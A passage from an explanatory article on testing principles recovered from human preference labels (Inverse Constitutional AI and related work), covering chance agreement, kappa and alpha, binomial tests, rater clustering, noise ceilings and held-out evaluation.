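# Baselines and Controls for Testing Recovered Preference Principles

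## How principles are recovered from human choices, and what a control must rule out

Principle recovery means trying to infer, from a record of people's choices, the rules that would explain them. The result can be a list of written rules, a utility function (which gives each option a number, with people tending to choose the option with the higher number), or a direction in the space of numbers inside a neural network. Written rules are the easiest to understand, and they have most of the same problems as the other forms.

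The data usually consist of preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the one a human rater preferred. AI developers collect many of these pairs to train language models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback and related methods, and to rank them, as the crowdsourced leaderboard Chatbot Arena does. Anyone who has trained a model on tens of thousands of these labels would like to know in plain words what the training rewarded.

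A preference label records a decision but not the reason for it, a gap that *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) takes as its starting point. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, a dataset whose raters also wrote down why they chose as they did. A user types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response apologises for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks for English. The other, which is longer, names the two words it cannot interpret and asks for context. The rater preferred the longer response because of its tone, describing the short one as "a little snarky" and its request for English as dismissive. Someone who saw only the label could easily infer that the rater wanted more detail, and a rule about detail would fit the label perfectly while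 missing the rater's reason.

### Inverse Constitutional AI, with one pair followed through it

Several later methods build on a procedure from Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. The name reverses constitutional AI, a training technique in which a language model gives feedback according to a written list of principles. A principle is a rule for choosing between responses, such as "select the more concise response", and the list is the constitution. In the inverse problem the choices are known and the constitution is not. Formally, the task is to find

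$$\arg\max_{c}\ \{\operatorname{agreement}(p_o,\, p_M(c))\ \text{ s.t. }\ |c| \le n\}$$

where $p_o$ stands for the original labels, $p_M(c)$ for the labels that a language model $M$ produces when it follows constitution $c$, and agreement for the percentage of pairs on which the two coincide. The constitution may hold at most $n$ principles. The cap matters, because without it a "constitution" could have one rule per pair, reproduce every label and explain nothing. Findeis and colleagues mostly use five principles.

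It is impossible to search every possible list of English sentences, so the algorithm approximates the best one in five steps. The training set contains 100 pairs of responses. In an invented example of one pair, the prompt asks how to keep a basil plant alive indoors. The rater preferred the first response, which is two sentences about light and water, to the second, which is nine numbered steps and a paragraph of encouragement.

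In the first step, a language model called the discoverer receives the pair and its label and proposes short rules that might explain the choice. It does this under two prompts, one of which asks for rules that select bad traits, because Findeis and colleagues found it hard to get a varied set from a single prompt. For the basil pair, it might propose selecting the response that is more concise, that avoids numbered lists, that mentions a windowsill, or (from the second prompt) that leaves out detail. By default, the discoverer works on one pair at a time, so it cannot check which of these differences recur across the other 99.

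The second step is clustering. An embedding model turns each proposed principle into a vector, and a standard algorithm (k-means) groups vectors that are close together. "More concise" ends up near "gets to the point quickly", which came from a pair about tax forms. The order of these two steps matters. Kostolansky's (2024) MIT thesis, also titled *Inverse Constitutional AI*, clustered the preference pairs first and then wrote principles for each cluster. The clusters followed the topics of the conversations rather than the preferences, so the basil pair would have been grouped with gardening questions.

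Third, the algorithm draws one principle at random from each cluster and discards the rest as duplicates. Suppose it keeps "more concise". *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025), which proposes a variant of the method, found in test runs that candidate principles were often tailored to the single pair they came from. An unlucky draw can make one of these represent its whole cluster. The variant instead takes the principle nearest the cluster's centre.

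The fourth step is testing. A language model reads each surviving principle against each training pair and records a principle vote: first response, second response, or not applicable. The prompt tells the model to vote even when it is unsure. Two numbers come out for each principle. Coverage is the share of pairs to which the principle applies, and accuracy is the share of those on which the vote matches the label. Suppose the votes on the basil rules come out like this:

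| Principle: select the response that… | Applies to | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is more concise | 80 of 100 | 48 | 32 | +16 |
| leaves out detail | 50 of 100 | 27 | 23 | +4 |
| avoids numbered lists | 30 of 100 | 14 | 16 | −2 |
| mentions a windowsill | 1 of 100 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The fifth step removes the windowsill rule, despite its perfect record, because the default threshold excludes any rule that covers less than 10% of the pairs. It also removes the rule about numbered lists because that rule is wrong more often than right. The algorithm ranks the remaining rules by the number of pairs they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top $n$.

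What remains is to check the constitution by reconstruction. A judge, which is again a language model, reads the constitution and a pair without its label and predicts the preferred response. Its instructions are to follow the rules where they apply and to choose at random where they don't. Given the basil pair and a constitution headed by "more concise", it should return the first response, which matches the label. The share of pairs on which this happens is the reconstruction accuracy. For $m$ pairs with labels $y_i$ and verdicts $\hat{y}_i$,

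$$\text{reconstruction accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i].$$

Ideally, principles are scored on preference pairs that were not used to derive them. Findeis and colleagues did this with AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 pairs, deriving constitutions from 65 pairs and scoring them on 65 others. They had only 9 and 12 pairs for two individual Chatbot Arena users, so they scored each user's constitution on the same pairs they derived it from. They acknowledge this and defend it by saying they aimed to describe those users' choices, not predict new ones.

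Clifford and colleagues use the word executor for whatever produces verdicts from a constitution. An executor may be a judge or a fixed rule, such as a majority of principle votes: if three principles favour the first response, one favours the second and one doesn't apply, the verdict is the first. Two executors can return different verdicts from the same list of principles, so reconstruction accuracy always measures a constitution and an executor together.

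### Other ways to get a high score

Suppose a recovered constitution scores 66%. Its publisher would like to claim that these principles carry information about these people's choices, but there are at least five ways to get that score without the claim being true.

A control must rule out luck. The invented conciseness rule was right on 48 of the 80 pairs it covered, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twenty. Luck is a bigger problem in very small samples. With nine pairs, a single verdict changes the score by 11 percentage points.

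Selecting from many candidates raises the risk of keeping a worthless rule. If 100 worthless rules with the same coverage are tested, about five will look as good as the conciseness rule, and the filtering step will favor those five. Clifford and colleagues had the standard procedure generate 400 candidates per dataset, cut them to 100 by clustering, and then picked 30 for their accuracy as a group on the training pairs. Averaged over 18 combinations of dataset and model, a majority vote over the chosen principles matched 69.5% of the training labels and 60.7% of the labels on unseen pairs. Almost nine points of the training score came from fitting those particular pairs. The accuracy of individual principles can fall much further. In one of the 18 runs (AlpacaEval, with the model DeepSeek v3.1 Chat), the selected principles had a mean accuracy of 88% in training and 59% on unseen pairs.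 More than half of them applied to fewer than 1% of the training pairs, so an accuracy of 100% was easy to reach.

A third possibility is that the judge didn't need the constitution. Language models have learned a great deal about what people like, partly from preference pairs like these, and can often pick the preferred response without help. One of the judge prompts that Findeis and colleagues use relies on this knowledge to fill gaps in the constitution. Clifford and colleagues note that a judge can smooth over vague wording, bring in criteria that the list lacks and settle conflicts using its own background preferences. All of this may raise the score without being evidence for the written rules.

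Principles can also be so general that they would fit anyone. One constitution that Findeis and colleagues recovered for a single Chatbot Arena user opens with "Select the response that provides a clear and accurate explanation." It is hard to imagine a rater who wants the opposite. The rule may predict this user's choices well, but it would also predict other users' choices, so we learn almost nothing from it about this user in particular.

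The last rival explanation is that the judge doesn't apply the rules it reads. This overlaps with the judge relying on its own preferences, but differs because a constitution can change the verdicts even when the judge doesn't follow its text. Findeis and colleagues suspect something like this in their experiments with reversed labels, where the constitution contains rules for picking responses the judge would normally reject. They suggest that a few such rules may push the model into an "opposite persona" that reverses its verdicts even on pairs that no rule covers. Reconstruction accuracy would then rise, but the wording of the individual rules would explain little of the increase.

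Each rival calls for its own comparison.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result to expect if the rival is right |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | Chance agreement on the same number of pairs | The score falls inside the range that random verdicts produce |
| Picking the best of many candidates | Scrambled-label control: rerun the whole recovery after randomising the training labels | The rerun fits its meaningless labels about as well |
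| The judge's own preferences | No-principles baseline: same judge, same pairs, no constitution | Accuracy hardly drops |
| Rules that fit anyone | Decoy principles of the same form and length, including ones recovered from other people | The decoys score about as high |
| A judge that ignores the rules | Reverse the principles, or give them to a fixed rule such as a majority of principle votes | Verdicts stay put under reversal, or part ways with the fixed rule |

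The controls cannot replace one another. A constitution made of platitudes can beat chance on a thousand unseen pairs, and a constitution that beats the no-principles baseline may do so because of a change of persona.

Most rows of the table depend on a null baseline, the score obtained when the information being tested for is known to be absent. This score often differs from what people tend to assume, which is 50% for a choice between two options or zero for a match between two texts. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) recover preferences with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the difference between two responses into a few features that a language model can then describe in words. To check the features, they took 5,000 pairs for which raters had written explanations and asked a language model whether each explanation matched any of the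 four features active on that pair. It did in 60.4% of cases. When they used four features drawn at random from those *not* active on the pair, 33.3% of the explanations still matched, presumably because short explanations and broad descriptions are easy to reconcile. The evidence for the features is the 27-point gap, because the 60.4% would have been close to uninterpretable without the baseline.

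Two more terms come from laboratory practice. A negative control is a run in which a sound method should find nothing, such as a recovery from scrambled labels. A positive control is a run in which a sound method should find a known answer. Positive controls are needed because a method that never finds anything would pass every negative control. Findeis and colleagues ran positive controls on small artificial datasets built from rules they chose, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon to raspberry ice cream.

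### Predicting, adding and causing

"This principle explains the choices" can mean three things, and the evidence for one is often offered as evidence for another.

The weakest meaning is that the principle predicts: on new pairs, its votes match the labels more often than chance allows. A stronger one is that it adds to prediction, so that someone who already had some other means of guessing the labels would guess better with the principle in hand. What counts as adding therefore depends on what the guesser already had. For a constitution the natural comparison is the judge with no constitution. Movva and colleagues use response length, since raters in many datasets favour longer answers and a great many features travel with length. For each feature they fit

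$$\Pr(y=1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

where $y=1$ means that the rater chose the first response, $z_j$ measures how much more of feature $j$ that response contains, $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count, and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into a probability. If $\beta_j$ stays clearly away from zero, the feature carries something that length doesn't. In the Chatbot Arena data, headings, lists and bold type pass this test easily: a response that has them wins 19 percentage points more often with length held constant.

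In the strongest sense, a recovered principle is one the rater actually used, so that it helped cause the choice. Neither kind of prediction establishes this. The most accurate of the constitutions that Findeis and colleagues derived from the ordinary AlpacaEval labels begins with a rule to select the response that includes redundant information. They doubt that any rater consciously followed it, and they are surely right. Redundancy may simply accompany thoroughness or length. Their wider test also casts doubt on the weaker claim that the rule predicts choices. When a smaller model applied a nearly identical rule to all 648 AlpacaEval pairs, the rule covered only 7% of them and matched the label on 45% of those, or about 21 of 47 pairs. That sample is too small to conclude much, but it doesn't suggest that raters prefer redundancy.

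The causal claim faces a deeper obstacle, which is that very different models can predict the same data almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories about them. Breiman (2001) gives the example of choosing the best five of 30 variables for a linear equation. There are about 140,000 possible choices, and usually many of them predict almost equally well. He writes out three possible equations with errors within 1% of one another. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, so each implies that a different set of variables matters. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points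 out that an analyst with many equally good models cannot tell which of them generated the data.

If anything, this problem is worse for constitutions than for equations, since there are far more English sentences than sets of five variables. Clifford and colleagues ran the standard procedure on PRISM, a dataset of conversations on value-laden and controversial topics, once with DeepSeek v3.1 Chat and once with GPT-4o-mini. The constitutions reached 65.7% and 66.0% on unseen pairs, a difference of roughly one pair in 400. But the first focuses on relationships, understanding the user's concern and staying in character, while the second favors invitations to elaborate, cashflow advice and regular maintenance. The researchers picked these two runs because their scores matched, so the example shows that such ties happen, not that they are common. The tie may mean that different principles predict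 people's choices equally well, or that both judges relied mostly on what they already knew about people's preferences. Only a no-principles baseline can distinguish these explanations.

None of the controls in the table can show that a rater used a principle. They can show that a constitution does better than chance, an unaided judge and someone else's constitution, but a rival constitution with quite different contents might pass the same tests. To find out what caused a choice, one could edit a response so that only one property changes, then show the new pair to the same raters. One could also ask raters for their reasons, as HelpSteer2 did, though people are known to be poor at describing their own reasoning. Movva and colleagues give the same caution about the written explanations in their own test.

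A principle that predicts raters' choices is useful even if it did not cause them, because a model trained on preference pairs learns from whatever correlates with the labels. If a rule favouring redundant answers predicted a dataset's labels, whoever trains a model on that dataset would want to know, because the model could learn to pad its answers.

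## How much agreement chance alone produces

Verdicts that have nothing to do with the human labels still match many of them. The chance level is the share of matches that such verdicts would get on average. To define it exactly, hold fixed how often the raters chose the first response and how often the executor picks it, and cut any link between the two on individual pairs. If the raters chose the first response in a share $a$ of the pairs and the executor picks it in a share $b$, they coincide on the first response in $ab$ of the pairs and on the second in $(1-a)(1-b)$. The chance level is therefore

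$$p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(b-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The right-hand form shows that chance agreement is 50% only when $a$ or $b$ equals one half. If both lean the same way, it is higher. Suppose the raters chose the first response 60% of the time, perhaps because some of them skimmed the second, and a judge picks the first response 80% of the time. They will agree on 56% of the pairs even if they share no view about the contents. A judge that always picks the first response would score 60%, and comparing that with 50% would make it look ten points better than chance.

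Randomly swapping the two responses in each pair, along with the label, brings $a$ to one half, so chance agreement is 50% however strongly the judge favours a position. According to *alpaca eval*, the AlpacaEval software randomises the order by default, and Clifford and colleagues swap the responses and flip the votes to balance their data. If a dataset contains every pair in both orders, the labels split exactly evenly, but 400 pairs and their mirrored copies still count as only 400 observations in any statistical test. Swapping also does not remove the judge's position bias. A judge that follows position on half the pairs and is perfect on the rest will score about 75%, since it is in effect guessing half the time.

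Ties lower the chance level. With three possible labels, the formula has a third product. If raters choose the first response in 40% of pairs, the second in 40% and a tie in 20%, and the judge uses the same proportions, chance agreement is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04, or 36%. If the judge cannot return a tie, chance agreement is 40% and the highest possible agreement is 80%. Dropping the tied pairs restores the 50% figure for shuffled data, but it also removes the pairs that raters found hardest to separate.

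### Agreement beyond chance: kappa and alpha

Because the chance level varies, a raw percentage is hard to compare across datasets. Cohen's kappa rescales it. Chance gives $p_e$ for free and leaves $1-p_e$ to earn. If the observed agreement is $p_o$, the executor has earned $p_o-p_e$ of that, so

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative below that. On shuffled pairs, where the chance agreement $p_e$ is one half, kappa equals $2p_o-1$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement. A reconstruction accuracy of 66% is therefore equivalent to a kappa of 0.32, although the kappa sounds much less impressive.

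Kappa behaves oddly when nearly all the labels are alike. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, built a benchmark of whether AI assistants know when a user's stored preference applies. Two people checked a sample of the material, and one of their tasks was to say whether the request was natural and answerable in each of 400 situations. They agreed on 97.75% of them, with a kappa of −0.010. One had accepted 397 and the other 394, and their three and six rejections fell on nine different situations. Two people who accept that often, and reject at random, will agree on

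$$p_e = \frac{397 \times 394 + 3 \times 6}{400^2} = 97.77\%$$

of the situations, a shade more than these two managed. When they checked whether 200 pairs of situations were properly matched, one person accepted all 200 and the other 199. They agreed on 99.5%, and kappa was exactly zero. Both also accepted all 400 stored preferences as still valid. Agreement was 100%, chance agreement was also 100%, and kappa was zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

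The two people's agreement therefore carries almost no information about whether they would spot the same bad request, though this doesn't mean they were careless. If all three of the first person's rejections had been among the second person's six, raw agreement would have risen by only 1.5 points, to 99.25%, but kappa would have risen to 0.66. The same two people also judged whether the stored preference applied in each situation, where the intended answer was yes for half and no for half. On that question they did agree on 99.25%, and kappa was 0.985.

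This problem affects judgments of whether a principle applies at all, but not shuffled preference labels, which split close to evenly. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) had two of its authors label 101 comparisons for ten traits, such as politeness and structured formatting. They agreed on whether politeness was relevant in 78% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.09. Across the ten traits, agreement on relevance averaged 82% and kappa 0.34. A principle's measured coverage is therefore less reliable than it looks, even when people make the judgments.

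Some researchers use a different coefficient. For *AfriEconQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about World Bank reports, three people checked the answers, and 92% of their labels were "correct". The paper reports a raw agreement of 88% and a Gwet's AC1 of 0.88. AC1's chance term shrinks when one label dominates, which avoids an unreasonably low figure, but no coefficient can supply missing information about rare labels. Publishing the counts, as Lu and colleagues do, is safer.

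Krippendorff's alpha approaches the matter through disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the share of rating pairs on the same item that disagree, and $D_e$ is the share expected if pairs were drawn at random from all the ratings pooled together. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits datasets in which different people rate different pairs. The 400 situations above received nine rejections among 800 ratings, so $D_o$ is 9/400, or 0.0225, $D_e$ is about 0.0223, and alpha is −0.010, the same as kappa. The two coefficients diverge when raters use the labels at different rates, because kappa uses each rater's own frequencies and alpha pools them. A rater who says "not applicable" far more often than the others therefore lowers alpha.

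*Feedback Forensics* is also the name of a toolkit, which measures how far a dataset of human choices favours traits such as verbosity. A language model decides which response in each pair shows more of the trait, and the toolkit compares those decisions with the human labels. A trait may apply to few pairs, so the toolkit multiplies kappa by relevance (another name for coverage) and calls the product strength. The model sees the responses in shuffled order, which is why Findeis and colleagues fix $p_e$ at one half. With that choice, if every pair has a human preference, strength simplifies:

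$$\text{strength} = (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1) \times \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Strength is the score Inverse Constitutional AI uses to rank its principles, divided by the size of the dataset. The invented conciseness rule, which is right on 48 of 100 pairs and wrong on 32, has a kappa of 0.20, a coverage of 0.80 and a strength of 0.16. An executor that followed only this rule, and chose at random wherever it didn't apply, would on average score 50% plus half the strength, or 58%.

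On 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, more structured formatting had the highest strength, at 0.17, followed by verbosity at 0.16. Conciseness had a strength of −0.09. By the same reading, someone who knew only that raters like structured formatting would predict about 58.5% of their choices. A strength of 0.10 could come from a rule that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time, or from one that is always right but applies to only a tenth of the pairs. Distinguishing these very different findings requires separate figures for accuracy and coverage.

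### The exact binomial test

Chance level is an average. A worthless constitution will land above it about half the time, so we also need to know how far above it luck can reach. Take $m$ pairs, each with a 50% chance of a match, independently of the others. The probability that a worthless executor gets $k$ or more right is

$$P(X \ge k) = \frac{1}{2^m}\sum_{i=k}^{m}\binom{m}{i}.$$

This is the one-sided exact binomial test. By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level if this probability is below 0.05.

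The AlpacaEval experiments in *Inverse Constitutional AI* used 65 test pairs in each run. The probability of getting at least 39 correct (60%) by chance is 6.8%, which is above the 5% significance threshold. For at least 40 correct (61.5%), it is 4.1%, which is low enough. A researcher who would have been equally interested in a score far below 50% should use a two-sided test, which puts 2.5% in each tail and requires at least 41 correct.

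Small tests also miss real effects. A constitution that would match 60% of labels in the long run reaches the threshold of 40 out of 65 a little less than half the time. An 80% chance of passing would require about 155 pairs, or about 620 if the true accuracy were 55%. When Findeis and colleagues repeated their experiment with reversed AlpacaEval labels on 324 test pairs, the constitution scored 61%. That is about four standard errors above the 50% expected by chance, whereas a similar score on 65 pairs would be right at the threshold.

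That distance in standard errors is the $z$ score, a convenient approximation for large samples:

$$z = \frac{k - m/2}{\sqrt{m}/2}.$$

A $z$ of 1.64 corresponds to the one-sided 5% threshold, and a rule that only guesses would exceed 4 about once in 30,000 tries. With fewer than about 20 pairs, it is better to sum the exact binomial probabilities than to use $z$. For example, a rule that is right on four of five pairs is 80% accurate, but coin flips would do at least as well 6 times in 32, or 19% of the time.

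The test assumes that the rule was fixed before anyone looked at the pairs. It proves nothing on the training pairs, because the filtering step has already selected rules that do well on them. The six runs of the AlpacaEval experiment also can't be pooled as 390 independent pairs, because each run drew its test set at random from the same 648 pairs and some will recur.

### The published table of possibly biased principles

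An appendix to *Inverse Constitutional AI* has a table suited to this test. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, half from PRISM and half from Chatbot Arena. They handpicked 19 that looked like possible biases and had GPT-4o-mini apply them to 648 pairs from AlpacaEval, 5,115 from Chatbot Arena and 7,490 from PRISM. For each principle and dataset, the table gives accuracy and then relevance. Multiplying these by the number of pairs recovers the counts, give or take a few because of rounding.

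| Principle: select the response that… | Dataset | Applies to | Right | Accuracy | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| provides a numbered list format | AlpacaEval | 79 | 58 | 73.4% | +4.2 |
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | AlpacaEval | 521 | 272 | 52.2% | +1.0 |
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | Chatbot Arena | 4,967 | 2,836 | 57.1% | +10.0 |
| presents a definitive stance without nuance | AlpacaEval | 70 | 41 | 58.6% | +1.4 |
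| assigns sole blame without context | AlpacaEval | 5 | 4 | 80.0% | +1.3 |
| assigns sole blame without context | PRISM | 464 | 192 | 41.4% | −3.7 |
| contains redundant information | Chatbot Arena | 655 | 260 | 39.7% | −5.3 |
| is overly general and vague | Chatbot Arena | 491 | 132 | 26.8% | −10.2 |

The rule about assigning blame has the highest accuracy in these rows, but that figure is the least trustworthy. The rule was right on four of five relevant pairs, which chance could easily produce, and the result on PRISM, with over 400 relevant pairs, is in the opposite direction. Findeis and colleagues print in grey any results based on fewer than 50 pairs. The numbered-list rule covers only 79 pairs in AlpacaEval, but it is right on 58 of them, far more than chance would plausibly produce.

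On AlpacaEval, the rule for overly long responses covers more than six times as many pairs as the list rule, but random guessing would still do at least as well about 17% of the time. This doesn't show that length is irrelevant there, because the data are compatible with any true accuracy from roughly 48% to 56%. On Chatbot Arena, the length rule's accuracy is only 57.1%, but over about 4,970 pairs that is ten standard errors above chance. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of pairs as well as the accuracy, so 57% over many pairs can be much stronger evidence than 80% over a few.

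Findeis and colleagues say the rule about a definitive stance performs well on both AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. The Chatbot Arena result supports this, since the rule was right on 57.1% of about 580 pairs ($z$ = 3.4). The AlpacaEval evidence is weak, because the rule was right on 41 of 70 pairs and coin flips would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

Accuracy far below 50% is as informative as accuracy far above it. The rule for vague responses is right on 26.8% of the Chatbot Arena pairs it covers, so its reverse, "select the response that is less general and vague", would be right on 73.2%. The reversed rule would predict those raters' choices better than the numbered-list rule, whose accuracy on the same dataset is 62.3%. The standard procedure filters out rules with low accuracy, so it finds the reverse only if the discoverer also proposed it. The rule for redundant information,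 listed first in one of the AlpacaEval constitutions, also falls well below chance when it is tested on enough pairs. Chatbot Arena raters tend to reject redundant answers, although they tend to choose long ones.

The same rule can do better than chance on one dataset and worse on another. A rule favouring neutrality over information is right on 58.0% of about 3,460 PRISM pairs and on 40.8% of about 520 from Chatbot Arena. Pooling the two datasets would average out much of the difference between two groups of people, or two kinds of conversation.

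Findeis and colleagues chose these 19 principles to illustrate biases, some of them well known, and favoured rules that had done well on the first 1,000 pairs or that rarely applied. The principles are therefore not a representative sample of what the method finds, and the table can't show how often a recovered principle beats chance. The larger effects would still survive a correction for testing 19 rules on three datasets, which raises the two-sided threshold for $z$ to about 3.3. The coverage figures are also uncertain. In the *Feedback Forensics* check against human labels, GPT-4o-mini agreed with people 91% of the time on which response was more verbose, but only 52% of the time on whether verbosity was relevant at all.

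### When the pairs are not independent

The $z$ of 10 for length is calculated as if the nearly 5,000 pairs were independent. If one person who likes long answers contributed 200 of them, the rule will be right on most of those 200 because of that one person's taste. Shared prompts also make labels dependent, since a request for a packing list makes a numbered list look good to everyone who rates the answers. The AlpacaEval data include about 650 examples with four raters each. That makes some 2,600 labels, but the number of independent tests of a principle is much closer to 650.

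Raters differ in ways that matter here. *Feedback Forensics* analyzes MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two non-experts rated each of 10,000 pairs. The strength of verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 in the two sets of expert labels and 0.37 in both sets of non-expert labels. All four sets cover the same pairs, so the gap comes from who was rating.

A standard approximation from survey statistics gives the size of the problem. If each rater contributes $n$ pairs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a rule's successes on two pairs from the same rater, the variance of the accuracy grows by a factor of

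$$1 + (n-1)\rho.$$

PRISM's 1,396 raters supplied about five pairs each. If we assume a within-rater correlation $\rho$ of 0.1, the variance increases by a factor of 1.4, and a $z$ of 13 shrinks to about 11. If 75 people had supplied the same pairs, at 100 each, the factor would be almost 11 and the $z$ would fall to about 4.

A bootstrap over raters corrects for this by estimating the uncertainty directly, without a guess at $\rho$. Each resample draws as many raters as the dataset contains, at random and with replacement, and includes all of a rater's pairs each time that rater is drawn. The accuracy is computed on each of a few thousand resamples, and the middle 95% of the results gives the uncertainty range.

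In a hypothetical test, ten raters each judge 100 pairs. A rule correctly predicts 50 choices for each of seven raters and 75 for each of the other three, so it is right on 575 of 1,000 pairs. The binomial test gives a $z$ of 4.7, and a bootstrap that resamples individual pairs gives an interval of about 54% to 61%. Resampling raters instead gives 50% to 65%. Nearly 3% of those draws include none of the three raters for whom the rule beats chance, so accuracy in those draws is 50%. The wider interval is the right one for a claim about people in general, because the evidence that the rule works comes from only three people. Even that interval is optimistic, since bootstrap intervals based on as few as ten raters tend to be too narrow.

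Published intervals often ignore how the data are grouped. *Feedback Forensics* computes its intervals from 10,000 resamples of individual votes, so they describe the uncertainty for those particular raters better than for new ones. Lu and colleagues do group their data, but by stored preference rather than by rater. Their 1,227 pairs of situations use only 45 preferences. Claude Opus 5 scores 64.9 points on their measure of how well a model tells the situations apart, with an interval from 58.2 to 70.6. That interval is more than 12 points wide, but it would have been at most about 8 if the 1,227 pairs had been independent.

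### The noise ceiling

People disagree with one another, so 100% agreement is also out of reach. If each pair's label is one rater's choice, an executor that doesn't know the rater does best by naming the response most people would prefer. The accuracy of this strategy is the noise ceiling, which equals the average share of people who side with the majority.

One can estimate it from how often two raters agree. Suppose each rater picks the majority's choice with probability $r$. Two raters agree when both do so or neither does, so their agreement is $A = r^2 + (1-r)^2$, and solving for $r$ gives

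$$r = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

*TripScore* (2025), a benchmark for travel plans, uses the three-label version, in which 71.7% agreement between human raters implies a ceiling of 83.9%. The ceiling is higher because noise from both raters lowers their agreement with each other, while only one rater's noise lowers an ideal executor's agreement with that rater.

The formula assumes that every pair is equally hard, and it overstates the ceiling when that's false. In a dataset where raters all agree on half the pairs and split evenly on the rest, two raters will agree on 75% of the pairs, and the formula gives a ceiling of 85%. But no executor can do better than 50% on the evenly split half, so the true ceiling is 75%.

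Ceilings need their own null baseline. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between graphic designs, has five raters per pair and reports a ceiling of 0.741. The paper describes this as the accuracy of one rater against the majority of the other four, but its formula divides the size of the larger camp by five, and that camp includes the rater's own vote. Five people tossing coins would score 0.69 on this measure. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, avoids this inflation by comparing each of four raters with the majority of the other three, so coin-tossers would score exactly 0.5.

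Speech recordings provide a starker case. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) reports ceilings of 0.887, 0.836 and 0.764 for three sets of paired audio clips. Each ceiling is the share of listeners who side with the majority, counting only pairs with a clear majority. In the set with the lowest ceiling, which compares commercial speech systems, 15 people rated each pair. When the researchers split them at random into two halves, the majorities of the two halves agreed only 53% of the time. Much of the apparent consensus behind the 0.764 was probably luck, since keeping only the pairs with a clear majority also keeps those where raters agreed by chance. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) deals with this by estimating the ceiling from one group of raters and scoring the classifier on another.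 It then treats a score clearly above the ceiling as a sign of leaked labels or a faulty ceiling rather than superhuman performance.

The ceiling also depends on how the labels were made. Findeis and colleagues took the majority vote of AlpacaEval's four raters and broke ties at random. If each rater agrees with the wider population's choice 75% of the time, the resulting label agrees with it 84% of the time, which raises the ceiling. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured the same effect. Switching from individual human labels to majority labels raised the models' agreement with people by 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha. Scores against majority labels therefore aren't comparable with scores against single votes.

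When raters barely agree, the ceiling drops towards the chance level, leaving little to measure. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether a language model can stand in for human raters by comparing agreement within an all-human panel with agreement in a panel that includes the model. If the humans agree very little, an uninformative model can pass. The paper recommends the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

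How good a middling score is depends on the ceiling. The constitutions that Clifford and colleagues recovered from PRISM matched about 66% of labels on unseen pairs. That captures nearly two thirds of what anyone could predict beyond chance if the ceiling is 75%, but less than half if it is 85%. On PRISM and Chatbot Arena, people rate responses to their own prompts, so there is usually one label per pair and no way to tell which ceiling is closer to the true one. Disagreement between people does not limit a constitution written for one person, who may have unusual but consistent tastes. Finding the ceiling for that person would require showing them the same pair twice.

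## Running the recovery on scrambled labels and on planted principles

The binomial test no longer applies when a method has chosen its rules by how well they fit the same pairs used in the test. The more candidate rules the method tries, the better the best one will appear to fit by chance.

Take a person who has labelled nine pairs. A worthless principle that applies to all nine gets at least eight right with probability 10/512, or 2%. Among 100 independent worthless candidates, the probability that at least one does so is

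$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{10}{512}\right)^{100} \approx 86\%.$$

There is even an 18% chance that one of them has a perfect record.

Real candidates differ from the ones this calculation assumes in two ways. They overlap, since "more concise" and "gets to the point quickly" succeed and fail on the same pairs, so 100 candidates amount to fewer than 100 independent tries. But the discoverer also wrote each candidate to explain a pair whose label it had seen, so each candidate starts with one match. It then needs only seven of the other eight, which happens by chance 3.5% of the time and raises the 86% to 97%.

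### Held-out pairs and corrections for many tests

The simplest remedy is to score the principles on pairs that weren't used to recover them. A worthless principle that got eight of nine right during recovery will score 50% on those pairs on average. The remedy works only if the test pairs don't influence any choice. A researcher who runs the algorithm with six random seeds and reports the constitution with the best test score has used the test pairs to choose it. The six constitutions that Findeis and colleagues recovered from reversed AlpacaEval labels matched between 53.8% and 72.3% of the test labels, with an average of 66.4%, so reporting only the best would have overstated the average by about six points.

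To test whether other models could use a single constitution, they properly chose the one that scored best on the training pairs. With it, GPT-4o matched 70.0% of the test labels, Claude 3 Opus matched 58.9%, and Claude 3 Haiku matched 59.7%.

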